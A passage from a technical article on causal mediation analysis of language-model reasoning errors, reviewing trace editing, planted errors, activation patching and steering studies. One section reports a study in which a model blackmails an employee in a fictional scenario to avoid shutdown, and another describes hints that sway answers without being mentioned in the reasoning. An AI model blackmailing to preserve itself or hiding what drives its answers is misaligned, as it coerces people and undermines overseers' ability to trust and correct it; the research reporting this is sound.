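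### Splitting difficulty into two parts

Separable effects do not require forcing the model to use a particular strategy. They assume that difficulty has two components, one that changes which strategy the model chooses and another that changes how well the model carries it out. In ordinary problems the two components rise together, but an experimenter may be able to vary them separately.

For example, researchers could write problems that look hard without requiring a harder calculation. An introduction might describe a multiplication as one that most experts get wrong, or present it as a quick warm-up. Combining the two introductions with short and long numbers gives four groups. The separable indirect effect on hard problems is the error rate when long numbers come with the intimidating introduction, minus the error rate when they come with the reassuring one. If the wording fully controlled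 the choice of strategy in our example, these rates would be 44% and 28%, for an effect of 16 percentage points.

Because the experimenter assigns both the wording and the numbers at random, hidden confounders of strategy and errors don't bias the comparison. The researchers don't even need strategy labels to calculate it. They do need labels to check whether the split worked:

- The use of shortcuts should depend only on the introduction. Long numbers with a reassuring introduction should produce shortcuts in 20% of runs, as on ordinary easy problems.
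- Among runs with the same strategy and the same numbers, the error rate should not depend on the introduction (unless a hidden confounder makes those runs differ in other ways).

The first check could easily fail, since the model has access to the length of the numbers. The introduction might also affect errors without changing the labelled strategy, by making the model write out its calculation more carefully, as the digit-by-digit prompt apparently did in *SenseMath*.

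Chen and Lin prove that the separable indirect effect can differ from zero without any mediation if both checks hold only on average. For instance, the wording might directly cause errors in some runs and prevent as many in others. The separable indirect effect equals the natural one if the separation holds in every individual run, which no experiment can confirm.

Breum and colleagues find separable effects easier to interpret in the peanut trial, because it is unclear how anyone would set an infant's immune response to a chosen value. It is similarly unclear how anyone would set a model's reasoning strategy when every available prompt changes other things too. But Breum and colleagues show that when researchers have only ordinary recorded runs, hidden confounding leaves exactly the same range of possible values for separable effects as for natural ones, so separable effects offer no extra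 protection. They advise choosing whichever answers the question and is easier to understand.

### What to report

Breum and colleagues recommend reporting a natural direct effect three times: as a single estimate, as a range without cross-world independence, and as a range that allows for hidden confounding. For a separable effect, they recommend the estimate and the range that allows for hidden confounding. The same practice suits indirect effects. For a language model, a credible report of a mediated effect should also include:

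- definitions of difficulty, strategy and error, and whether the indirect effect is total, pure, interventional or separable;
- the number of runs and the error rate for each strategy at each difficulty level, so that readers can see which comparisons rest on a handful of runs;
- the total, direct and indirect effects in percentage points, with confidence intervals from resampling whole problems;
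- the accuracy of the strategy labels, checked separately for right and wrong answers at each difficulty level;
- the estimate before and after adjusting for recorded covariates, and a comparison of runs on the same problem where there are enough of them;
- the value of ρ at which the indirect effect reaches zero, and the value at which its confidence interval first includes zero;
- the most plausible hidden confounders by name, the direction in which each would bias the result, and how they might compare in strength with the recorded covariates.

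In the newscast experiment, for example, the estimate reaches zero at ρ = −0.68, but the confidence interval already includes zero at ρ = −0.49. Reporting only the first number would make the result look more robust than it is.

If familiarity or an early mistake could plausibly produce a correlation as large as the threshold, researchers should report that shortcuts and errors occur together on hard problems, but leave open how many of the errors the shortcuts cause.

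## What happens to errors when the written reasoning is changed?

Researchers can also change the reasoning themselves. They keep the question fixed, replace or corrupt part of the trace, let the model continue from the altered text, and compare the new answer with the original. Because they decide which runs to alter, a hidden confounder such as familiarity can't influence that choice.

### What each kind of change estimates

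Researchers can estimate a controlled direct effect of difficulty by forcing every run to use one strategy and repeating the prompt at each difficulty level. For GPT-4.1-mini, the digit-by-digit prompt in *SenseMath* would give an effect of 61 points between four and eight digits, although much of that may come from the token limit.

Inserting the reasoning from another condition approximates a natural indirect effect, and as with activation patching, the direction determines which one. Giving a model the untreated question with the trace it wrote under treatment estimates the pure indirect effect, while giving it the treated question with the untreated trace estimates the total indirect effect. This is hard to do when the treatment changes the problem's difficulty, because a trace that multiplies 47 by 36 contains the wrong numbers for an eight-digit problem.

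Corrupting a step measures how much a mistake in the trace affects the answer at one difficulty level, which is the effect of the mediator on the outcome. It doesn't measure an indirect effect of difficulty, because the researcher introduced the mistake.

### Moving a trace to another question

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) used a changed question as the treatment. For example, they replaced the god Vulcan with Neptune in a question about which gods resemble Poseidon. They then gave models the original question with the reasoning for the changed one, and called the fall in accuracy the natural indirect effect. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this effect was 56 points for ChatGPT and 21 for GPT-4. Changing the question but keeping the original reasoning gave a direct effect of 1 point for ChatGPT and 30 for GPT-4.

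These figures show whether a model relies more on the text or on the question when the two conflict. They don't show how many errors come from the reasoning a model would normally write, since reasoning about another problem usually leads to a wrong answer. For smaller models, Paul and colleagues inserted reasoning written by GPT-4 and called the result a controlled indirect effect, but it is better described as the effect of inserting another model's text.

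In the later paper *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) left MMLU questions intact but added a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain wrong option. They took reasoning traces that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had written with the hint, cut them off after each sentence, and placed the partial traces after the same question without the hint. The model then continued each partial trace 100 times. The more of the hinted trace it received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. This rate usually rose gradually, so the hint seems to work through many small biases in the reasoning.

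The result is a pure indirect effect of the hint on wrong answers, but only for selected traces. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each question, one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The average effect over all hinted traces would be smaller.

### Planted errors on easy and hard tasks

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses a treatment closer to ours and compares tasks that differ in how often the model solves them. The researchers collected problems that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They then altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they inserted false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option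 was correct.

The table gives the share of planted errors that led to a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

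The models always chose the most likely next token, so without the planted error they would have repeated their correct answers. Each percentage is therefore the effect of the error on the answer. For Gemma, a planted error adds about 4 percentage points to the error rate on GSM8K and 41 on BIG-Bench Hard. If the mediator is the correctness of a step, this difference is an interaction between difficulty and the mediator.

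The DeepSeek model is less sensitive to planted errors and doesn't follow the same order. The paper suggests that it learned to check its own work during training. The errors also came in the numbered steps after its long thinking section, when it may already have worked out the answer.

### Difficulty or the kind of error?

GSM8K was the easiest task for Gemma and also the only one with numerical errors in the main comparison. The researchers therefore ran the missing combinations, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the hard task:

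| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors of both kinds were more harmful on the harder task, by 61 points for numerical errors and 12 points for errors in statements. Larger numerical errors were no more harmful than smaller ones. Adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer in 6.1% of cases on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic.

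The kind of error also matters a lot on the hard task, where the two rates differ by 46 points. This is hard to see in the paper's regression, which attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. The regression's highest difficulty level contains only numerical errors on multistep arithmetic, so their especially large effect counts mostly as an effect of difficulty. The paper's "interaction" (0.4%) is between difficulty and the kind of error, and doesn't measure how much more a mistake matters on hard problems.

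Comparing the 29 MMLU subjects with enough data avoids some of these problems, because all the questions have four options and received the same kinds of false statement. Planted errors led to wrong answers in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy is 93%, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where its accuracy is 36%. The subjects still differ in more than difficulty, but this comparison is stronger evidence than the one between whole collections.

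The 40.9% figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of runs and found wrong answers in 6 of the 25 from BIG-Bench Hard (24%), while the automatic marking had counted 11 (44%). The automatic marking had misread some answers given as words or option letters. The two people also found wrong answers in 4 of 27 MMLU runs and none of 8 GSM8K runs. The three collections therefore rank in the same order as under automatic marking, but the difference between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU could easily be chance. The fault didn't affect numerical answers, so the multistep arithmetic result is more reliable.

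A bigger limitation for mediation is that the study includes only problems the model had solved, so it leaves out the ordinary failures that a mediation analysis has to explain. The restriction excluded 42% of the BIG-Bench Hard problems but only 14% of the GSM8K problems.

The study also doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes themselves. Suppose a model made a numerical mistake on 5% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, and its own mistakes did as much harm as the planted ones. The total indirect effect through these mistakes would be 0.15 × 64.5 = 9.7 points, and the pure indirect effect would be 0.15 × 3.9 = 0.6 points. Without the actual rates on easy and hard problems, we can't use the planted mistakes to estimate how much of the effect of difficulty passes through mistakes in the trace.

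### Scrambling the whole trace

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, changed much more of the trace. In mathematics problems, they replaced the numbers in the reasoning with random ones and asked for the answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.2% to 1.8%. Supplying correct reasoning raised it to 100%. Neither change clearly affected GPT-3.5's accuracy at addition.

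In a follow-up, *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that randomising the reasoning barely changed GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K (94.6% to 93.2%) or nine-digit addition (99.8% to 99.4%). On three-digit multiplication, which was harder for it, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0%. GPT-4 apparently followed the written reasoning when it couldn't easily do the task without it, which fits the results with planted errors.

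Other results from Fu and colleagues show that accuracy alone doesn't predict how much a model relies on its trace. GPT-4 solved only 68.8% of the problems in LogiQA, a set of logic questions, but randomised reasoning lowered its accuracy by just half a percentage point. DeepSeek-R1 solved at least 99% of the addition problems and at least 99% of the multiplication problems, but randomised reasoning reduced its accuracy to 27.8% on addition and 65.2% on multiplication.

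Both papers also tested whether a misleading remark in the instructions, such as a user's wrong guess, changed the answer when the reasoning stayed the same. They describe a model as following an ideal causal chain on a task if the reasoning affects its answers and the remark doesn't. Bao and colleagues found that larger models did not reliably come closer to this ideal, and that fine-tuning and training on human preferences weakened the causal chain.

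Fu and colleagues qualified that picture by adding reasoning models, which followed the ideal chain in 19 of 30 combinations of model and task (63%), compared with 9 of 30 (30%) for ordinary models. The advantage was largest for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and followed the chain in 10 of 12 combinations. Three models trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces followed it in 9 of 18, the same rate as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model.

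These counts depend heavily on sample size, because an effect that isn't statistically significant counts as no effect. Fu and colleagues recorded no causal link when randomised reasoning reduced GPT-4's accuracy by 4.9 points on a logic test with 204 questions, but they recorded one when it reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 6.7 points on another test with 600 questions. Most of the ordinary models worked on GSM8K, while the reasoning models had harder mathematics problems, which may explain a little of the difference between the groups. The treatments were altered text and misleading remarks, so none of these results measures the effect of difficulty.

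### Steps that determine the answer

When scrambled reasoning leads to a wrong answer, the model may have followed the text or become confused. To distinguish these cases, *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from the intermediate steps. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, a model fills in a checklist of weighted true-or-false items, which determine the score. The researchers changed some items and asked the model for the score again. They did the same with fact-checking questions, queries about tables and the variable values in a program.

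The tests covered 12 models with up to 235 billion parameters and measured whether the answer matched the written steps before and after the edit. A matching answer can still be wrong, because if the edit introduces a mistake, a model that follows it gives a wrong answer to the original question.

Qwen3-235B's predictions of a program's output matched its own steps 74% of the time but the edited steps only 17% of the time. The model probably worked out the answer from the program itself. Llama-3.1-70B's chemistry scores, by contrast, matched the checklist 70% of the time before the edit and 77% after it. A model seems to rely less on intermediate steps when it can reach the answer without them, much as Gemma did on GSM8K.

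Somov and colleagues summarise the results as a gap, which is the share of answers that matched before the edit minus the share that matched both before and after it. Averaged over the models, the gap was 18 points in chemistry grading, 24 in fact-checking and program tracing, and 7 for tables. A model that based every answer on the edited reasoning would still have a gap if it sometimes added up the items wrongly. Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 6 points in chemistry, although its scores matched more often after the edit than before.

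To remove such calculation errors, the researchers gave models a tool that applied the rule, so the models only had to pass it the steps. The gap then fell below 3 points in most cases. Because the tool produced the answer, this shows that most models could read and copy the edited steps, but not that they would have used them when answering alone.

The models followed edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one. This may be partly because corrections were possible only where the model had got the steps wrong, and those cases were probably harder.

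Stronger instructions had inconsistent effects. Telling Qwen3-8B to treat the steps as the ultimate truth raised the share of answers that matched both times from 52% to 63% in chemistry grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. After the model was fine-tuned to follow edited steps, the share was 73% in chemistry grading and 29% in fact-checking. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model will use an inserted strategy just because they tell it to.

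### Text the model would not write

A model might never have produced the inserted sentence at that point by itself. Macar and colleagues tested whether this matters in a fictional scenario where a model could blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from another model or from a different run of the same model. For comparison, they let the model continue many times from the same point and kept the sentences that expressed the intended idea.

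Handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little on average. The model's own sentences had larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. About a quarter of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11% of the model's own. The comparison is imperfect because two sentences can express the same general idea with different force, but it suggests that unnatural edits can make the written reasoning seem less important than it is.

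Models can also restore what a researcher removes. Macar and colleagues deleted a sentence, let the model continue, and deleted the idea again if it came back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four deletions, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. Deleting a plan only once could make it look unimportant, because the model may write it again.

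The planted errors in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* have both problems. A model rarely declares a wrong option correct in the middle of sound reasoning, so it may ignore or repair such an error more easily than one it made itself. The results don't establish whether the model ignored or repaired the error, because among the runs that still ended in a correct answer, the share labelled as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge model's instructions. Those instructions didn't affect the share of wrong answers.

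### Changing a strategy instead of a step

None of these experiments changes the strategy from systematic calculation to a shortcut, which is the change in the running example. If a researcher changes a digit in a column multiplication, the model is still multiplying in columns. The planted errors show that a wrong step does more harm on harder tasks, but a shortcut isn't necessarily a wrong step.

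Researchers could come closer by combining matched pairs of problems with the model's own text:

1. Run the model on the easy version of a problem and record its strategy.
2. Sample many openings on the hard version, and choose one at random from those that commit to the same strategy.
3. Let the model continue from that opening and mark the answer.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and compare the error rate with that of ordinary runs on the hard versions.

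In the running example, this comparison would give the total indirect effect of 16 points. The question stays the same and the model writes all the text, so neither the model's familiarity with the question nor sentences it didn't write would bias the comparison.

The openings should stop before any calculation begins, or they could contain an early mistake as well as the strategy. The researchers would also have to check that the model follows the strategy stated in the opening. If the model never starts a hard problem with the strategy it used on the easy one, the researchers would have no natural opening to select.

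## What do interventions on internal activations add?

Editing a trace changes only the text a model reads, but a model can follow a strategy it never writes down. Researchers with access to a model's activations can change those instead. This lets them directly calculate some quantities that studies of people can only estimate under untestable assumptions.

### Patching as a natural effect

In activation patching, the mediator is the activation of a chosen component, such as an attention head. With an easy and a hard version of a problem, the procedure is:

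1. Run the model on the hard version and save the component's activation, M(1).
2. Run the model on the easy version and record the result, Y(0).
3. Run the model on the easy version again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one. The software computes everything after that point as usual, and the result is Y(0, M(1)).

The third result minus the second is the pure indirect effect through that component. Swapping the two versions gives Y(1, M(0)) and the total indirect effect.

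A network computes the same output for the same input, apart from the random choice of tokens, so the second and third runs differ only because of the patch. If the answer comes at the end of a long trace, researchers can switch off the randomness or average over many runs.

Nobody can carry out the third step on a person. In Pearl's aspirin example, doctors would need to know how much aspirin each patient would have taken if given the drug. Vig and colleagues pointed out that language models don't have this problem, because researchers can get a model's output for the same sentence under any intervention.

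In a gender-bias study, replacing "nurse" with "man" raised GPT-2's ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. The researchers then patched attention heads using different sentences, in which the treatment changed "she" to "he". In the smallest standard GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them.

### Does full access remove confounding?

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls neural networks complete causal graphs, because their components and connections fully explain how an input becomes an output. If researchers can see and set every variable, there seem to be no hidden confounders.

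This is correct for a named set of activations and a given pair of prompts. The researcher sets the component's value, so familiarity with the problem or low confidence can't influence it. Cross-world independence is also unnecessary, because M(0) and Y(1, M(0)) are both measured on the same problem. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the chosen pairs represent other problems. However, the treatment is the entire difference between the two prompts, so if the hard version also has a different topic, the measured effect includes the effect of the topic.

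The claim doesn't extend to strategies, because no component of a network is labelled as a strategy, such as a shortcut. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of this research, describes the task as finding which nodes of the detailed computation graph belong in a simpler causal graph. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats mediation analysis as a special case of a general theory of when a simple causal graph correctly describes a detailed one. To study strategies this way, researchers would have to find activations for which swapping them between runs has the same effect as changing the strategy in the graph of difficulty, strategy and errors.

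If researchers choose too few activations, they will count part of the effect of strategy as direct. Choosing too many is just as misleading. Suppose the two prompts have the same length and researchers copy one layer's hidden states at every token from the hard run into the easy one. The later layers then compute exactly the same next token as in the hard run. The whole effect on that token passes through the layer, whichever layer they chose, so they learn nothing about strategy from the result.

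The copied states also contain the hard problem's numbers, so a model that receives them might correctly answer the hard problem, and the marking program would count that as an error on the easy one.

Patching is also difficult when prompts differ in length. An eight-digit number has more tokens than a two-digit number, so many tokens in the hard prompt have no counterpart in the easy one. One solution is to patch only at the last token, as in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025). Some of its prompts list cities with the capitals of their countries, and others list universities with their countries' telephone codes. The researchers copied the output of two attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 27B from a telephone-code prompt into a capital prompt. In at least 73% of cases, the capital of the country in the telephone-code prompt rose into the model's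 ten most likely answers, usually from a rank in the hundreds or thousands.

A few heads can therefore carry one piece of information, in this case the country, between different kinds of prompts. But these answers are short and don't require written reasoning. A strategy develops over hundreds of tokens, and each token can depend on parts of the prompt that the researchers didn't patch.

Researchers could avoid the length problem by using pairs such as 4,000 × 7,000 and 4,379 × 7,868, which differ in difficulty but have the same number of digits. They would look for activations that change the strategy when copied from the easy run into the hard one, and check that the model still uses the hard problem's numbers. Copying the same activations from another hard problem that the model solves with its usual hard-problem strategy should not change the strategy. If the activations passed these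 checks, the change in errors would be a total indirect effect of difficulty through something close to a strategy.

### Steering confidence

In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues combined an intervention on activations with a formal mediation analysis to find out whether models use their confidence to decide when to decline a question. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They excluded a Llama model because it declined only 4% of the questions.

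The models first chose among four answers, and then had abstaining as a fifth option. Confidence was the probability a model gave to its chosen answer in the first round, rescaled to match accuracy on separate questions. In the second round, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% of all questions in the first round.

One of the regressions for GPT-4o comes close to using difficulty as the treatment, measured as the share of 20 runs in which the model answered the question correctly. Confidence predicted abstention much better than difficulty did, and difficulty added little once the regression included confidence (p = 0.053). We would expect this if difficulty affects abstention mainly through confidence. But the difficulty score comes from the same model's answers, and something else, such as familiarity with the topic, could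 influence both confidence and abstention.

For the causal test, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They averaged its activations over 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it wasn't, all answered correctly, and subtracted one average from the other. They added multiples of this difference to the activations while the model answered 500 other questions. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. It abstained on 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence, where both rates are averages over layers 30 to 40.

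The mediation analysis divides this effect between two mediators. The first is the change in the difference between the highest confidence among the four answers and the confidence of the option to abstain, which accounts for 67.1% of the total effect. The second is a change in the decision rule, meaning how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence, which accounts for 26.2%. The cluster bootstrap intervals for the two indirect effects are narrow, at −0.65 to −0.47 and −0.24 to −0.19 in log odds. Adjusting for difficulty raises the first mediator's share to 71.0%.

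### Can we trust the percentages?

The steering result is strong evidence that the direction influences abstention, but the percentages are much less certain. The researchers state two assumptions: nothing confounds steering with abstention, and steering changes confidence before confidence changes abstention. The first holds by design, because they applied every steering strength to every question. The analysis also requires that nothing confounds the mediators with abstention, which assigning the steering doesn't guarantee. Comparing each question with its own unsteered run removes stable differences between questions, but steering could still have other effects, such as greater caution, that change both confidence and abstention.

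The first mediator is also almost the same as the outcome. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the fifth option had a higher probability than any of the other four, and the mediator comes from those same probabilities. Without steering, average confidence was 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining. On a question with these values, a net shift of more than 0.12 towards abstaining makes the model abstain. The mediator will therefore explain much of the effect, whatever goes on inside the model.

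The second mediator has a similar problem, because the researchers calculated it from curves fitted to the abstentions it is supposed to explain. The steering direction may also partly represent a preference for the fifth option, abstaining, rather than confidence alone, because they chose its high-confidence and low-confidence questions by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of abstaining. They could check this by steering the model when it has no option to abstain.

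The percentages also leave out the direct effect. With it included, the shares add up to about 133%, because the effects in this logistic model sum to −1.09, while the total effect is −0.82.

Finally, abstaining is different from answering incorrectly. When steering changed from the strongest low-confidence setting to the strongest high-confidence setting, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. But it answered 93% of questions instead of 33.5%, so wrong answers rose from about 14% of all questions to 43%. The mediation analysis doesn't cover this increase, most of which comes from answering more often.

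### Checking steps in the Tower of Hanoi

*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* is closer to our question because it studies both strategies and the accuracy of the final solution. Its task is adapted from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss 20b and 120b, which solve about 95% of the problems at high reasoning effort. They identified six common reasoning patterns, including systematic search, analogies and a more human-like strategic approach.

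Within the strategic approach, the researchers corrected the model's mistaken verifications of its own steps in some traces and corrupted correct ones in others. These changes affected the accuracy of the final solution, which is evidence that the mediator, here the quality of verification, affects the outcome.

Both models have Mixture-of-Experts layers, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Mediation analysis showed that a small set of these experts had strong effects on verification, and combining their outputs could make the models verify their work.

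These two findings suggest that the experts affect verification, which in turn affects accuracy. But we can't multiply the two effects to get an indirect effect, because the verifications the experts produce might affect accuracy less than the ones the researchers edited. Difficulty also wasn't the treatment, so a mediation analysis of difficulty would still have to show that models verify their steps less often, or less accurately, on harder puzzles.

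### Moving reasoning into a direct answer

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) uses the instruction to reason as the treatment and the correctness of the answer as the outcome. LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. LLaMA solved 84.6% with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. Qwen solved 89.2% with it and 19.8% without it.

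The researchers copied the hidden state at a single token of the written reasoning into the direct-answer run, at the same layer and at the last token of the prompt, then let the model continue by itself. They repeated this for every token of the reasoning and about half of the layers. For 99.5% of the problems in LLaMA and 99.7% in Qwen, at least one patch led to the right answer. For LLaMA, these included all but six of the roughly 200 problems it had got wrong with written reasoning.

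Those percentages are less impressive than they sound because each problem gets so many attempts. A trace of 150 tokens in a model with 32 layers allows about 2,400 patches. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The success rate of individual patches is more informative. In LLaMA, it ranged from 18.2% to 32.7% depending on the layer, well above the 8.7% accuracy of direct answers.

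Part of this gain doesn't depend on what the hidden state contains. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% of those patches still produced the right answer. Disturbing the model may sometimes be enough to stop it from answering immediately.

Many of the hidden states may contain the instruction to work step by step, rather than the solution, as the title suggests they do. In LLaMA, patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for patches from the numbers in a calculation. Patches from the first quarter of the trace worked best, although the model has done little of the calculation by then. Patches from verbs and names also led more often to a full written solution, while those from mathematical tokens tended to produce short answers that were usually wrong. If this interpretation is right,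 the patch changes the model's strategy, which then produces the answer.

The experiment shows what a hidden state can make the model do when researchers put it in a new place. It doesn't measure how much of the benefit of written reasoning normally passes through that state. The result isn't a natural indirect effect in the strict sense, because the last token of the direct-answer prompt would never have the hidden state of a verb from the middle of a solution, under either instruction.

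### When the measurement changes the mechanism

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found that an intervention can change the process it is meant to measure. They had gpt-oss 20b add pairs of three-digit numbers in small written steps. In a trace containing 511 + 30 = 541, for example, they changed 511 to 611 and recorded whether the model then wrote 641, which follows from the changed number, or 541. The model followed the changed number 39.3% of the time, averaged over five kinds of step.

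Kang and colleagues suspected that the model relies on its written steps until something looks wrong, though this result could also mean that it mostly ignores them. They let the model continue after a changed number and checked 60 traces by hand. It explicitly corrected the error in 44, reached the right answer without an explicit correction in 14, and carried the error through to the end in only 2.

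They tested this idea on one kind of step by controlling the model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the earlier ones. While the model processed the changed number, they forced it to use attention patterns recorded from 20 other additions without errors. It then followed the changed number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. When they instead used attention patterns from runs that also contained a changed number, it followed the changed number 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention alone didn't cause the increase.

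Patching at different layers supported the same explanation. The model mostly followed the changed number when the researchers introduced it in layers 5 to 19, and mostly gave its original sum when they introduced it earlier or later. They interpret this to mean that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then shifts its attention elsewhere, but that a change made in the middle layers comes too late for the early layers to detect.

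The 73.3% figure indicates how far the model relies on the written number when nothing is wrong. The 21.1% figure is more relevant to errors, because a model that wrote 611 by mistake would process the same text and have the same chance to recover. However, models may make most of their mistakes on problems where they are also less likely to detect them. The study measured whether the next sum followed the changed number, and it used only easy problems, so it can't show how the chance of recovery varies with difficulty.

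### Backups and redundant causes

When researchers change one component of a model, other components can also respond. In a well-known example, GPT-2 has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Attention heads called name movers help it choose "Mary", and backup heads can take over some of this role when researchers disable the name movers.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured each head's effect on the correct name's lead over the wrong one, in logits (the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities). For one name mover, copying its activation from the intact prompt into a run on an altered prompt raised the lead by 2.58. Copying its altered activation into the intact run lowered the lead by 0.29. If the intact prompt is the treatment, the first figure is the pure indirect effect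 and the second is the total indirect effect. They differ because of interaction between the head and the rest of the model, the same quantity that adds 12 points to the error rate in our running example.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that this interaction is limited by how much the change of prompt alters the component, how much it alters everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, ranking GPT-2's heads by either effect gave almost the same order (a correlation of 0.996). With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10 in a larger version of GPT-2. This may explain why Vig and colleagues, who changed a single pronoun, found so little interaction. Easy and hard problems usually differ by much more than a word, so a patching study of difficulty should report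 both effects.

Redundancy can hide a cause completely. Suppose two components, A and B, both become active when a hard problem makes our example model switch to a shortcut, and either is enough to cause the switch. The effects on the error rate would be:

| Components patched | Easy activations copied into hard runs (total indirect effect) | Hard activations copied into easy runs (pure indirect effect) |
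|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 points | 4 points |
| B only | 0 points | 4 points |
| Both | 16 points | 4 points |

Patching one component at a time in the hard runs would suggest that neither matters. Patching both together reveals the effect, but a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs to test and far more groups of three or more. Altering more heads can also have a smaller effect. In GPT-2, altering the 26 heads known to perform the name task reduced the correct name's lead by 4.75, while altering all 144 reduced it by only 3.68. With those 26 heads disabled, the others were pushing the model towards the wrong name.

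Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose holding some later components at their original values so that they can't compensate for the patch. With ordinary patching of each group of heads, the backups seemed more important than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14), but the name movers seemed more important when later components were held fixed (1.16 against 0.60). To avoid testing every group, they train a program to search for the sets of components with the largest effects.

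Holding components fixed shows more accurately what normally produces the answer, but it changes the quantity being measured. A developer who wants to know how many errors a repair would prevent needs the effect measured without holding components fixed, because backup components will also respond to the repair. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it, because its size and sign help show what a component does.

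### Activations that no prompt produces

Some interventions, such as replacing an activation with its average over many prompts, give a component a value that it would never have on any prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that averaging therefore doesn't define a pure indirect effect. Steering has the same limitation, since the researcher chooses its strength. If steering towards "easy" prevented ten errors in every hundred, dividing those ten points by the total effect of difficulty wouldn't give the proportion mediated, because stronger steering might have prevented fifteen.

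An unnatural activation can create an effect that doesn't occur in ordinary runs. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a normally unimportant representation activated a dormant pathway and altered the output. A patch can therefore make an irrelevant component look like a cause. It can also hide a real cause if other components compensate for the change.

Researchers reduce this risk by copying activations from real runs, keeping changes small and comparing them with random changes of the same size. Kumaran and colleagues limited each change to 6% of the typical activation size. But a large effect doesn't prove that an activation is natural. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, doubling the copied activations often worked better than copying them unchanged, while quadrupling them sometimes made the results worse.

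Copying activations from real runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because a natural effect is defined by a mixture of two conditions. Y(0, M(1)) combines the activation from a hard problem with the rest of the run on an easy one, a combination the model may never have processed during training. The more the two problems differ, the less certain it is that the model's response to the mixture reflects how it normally works.
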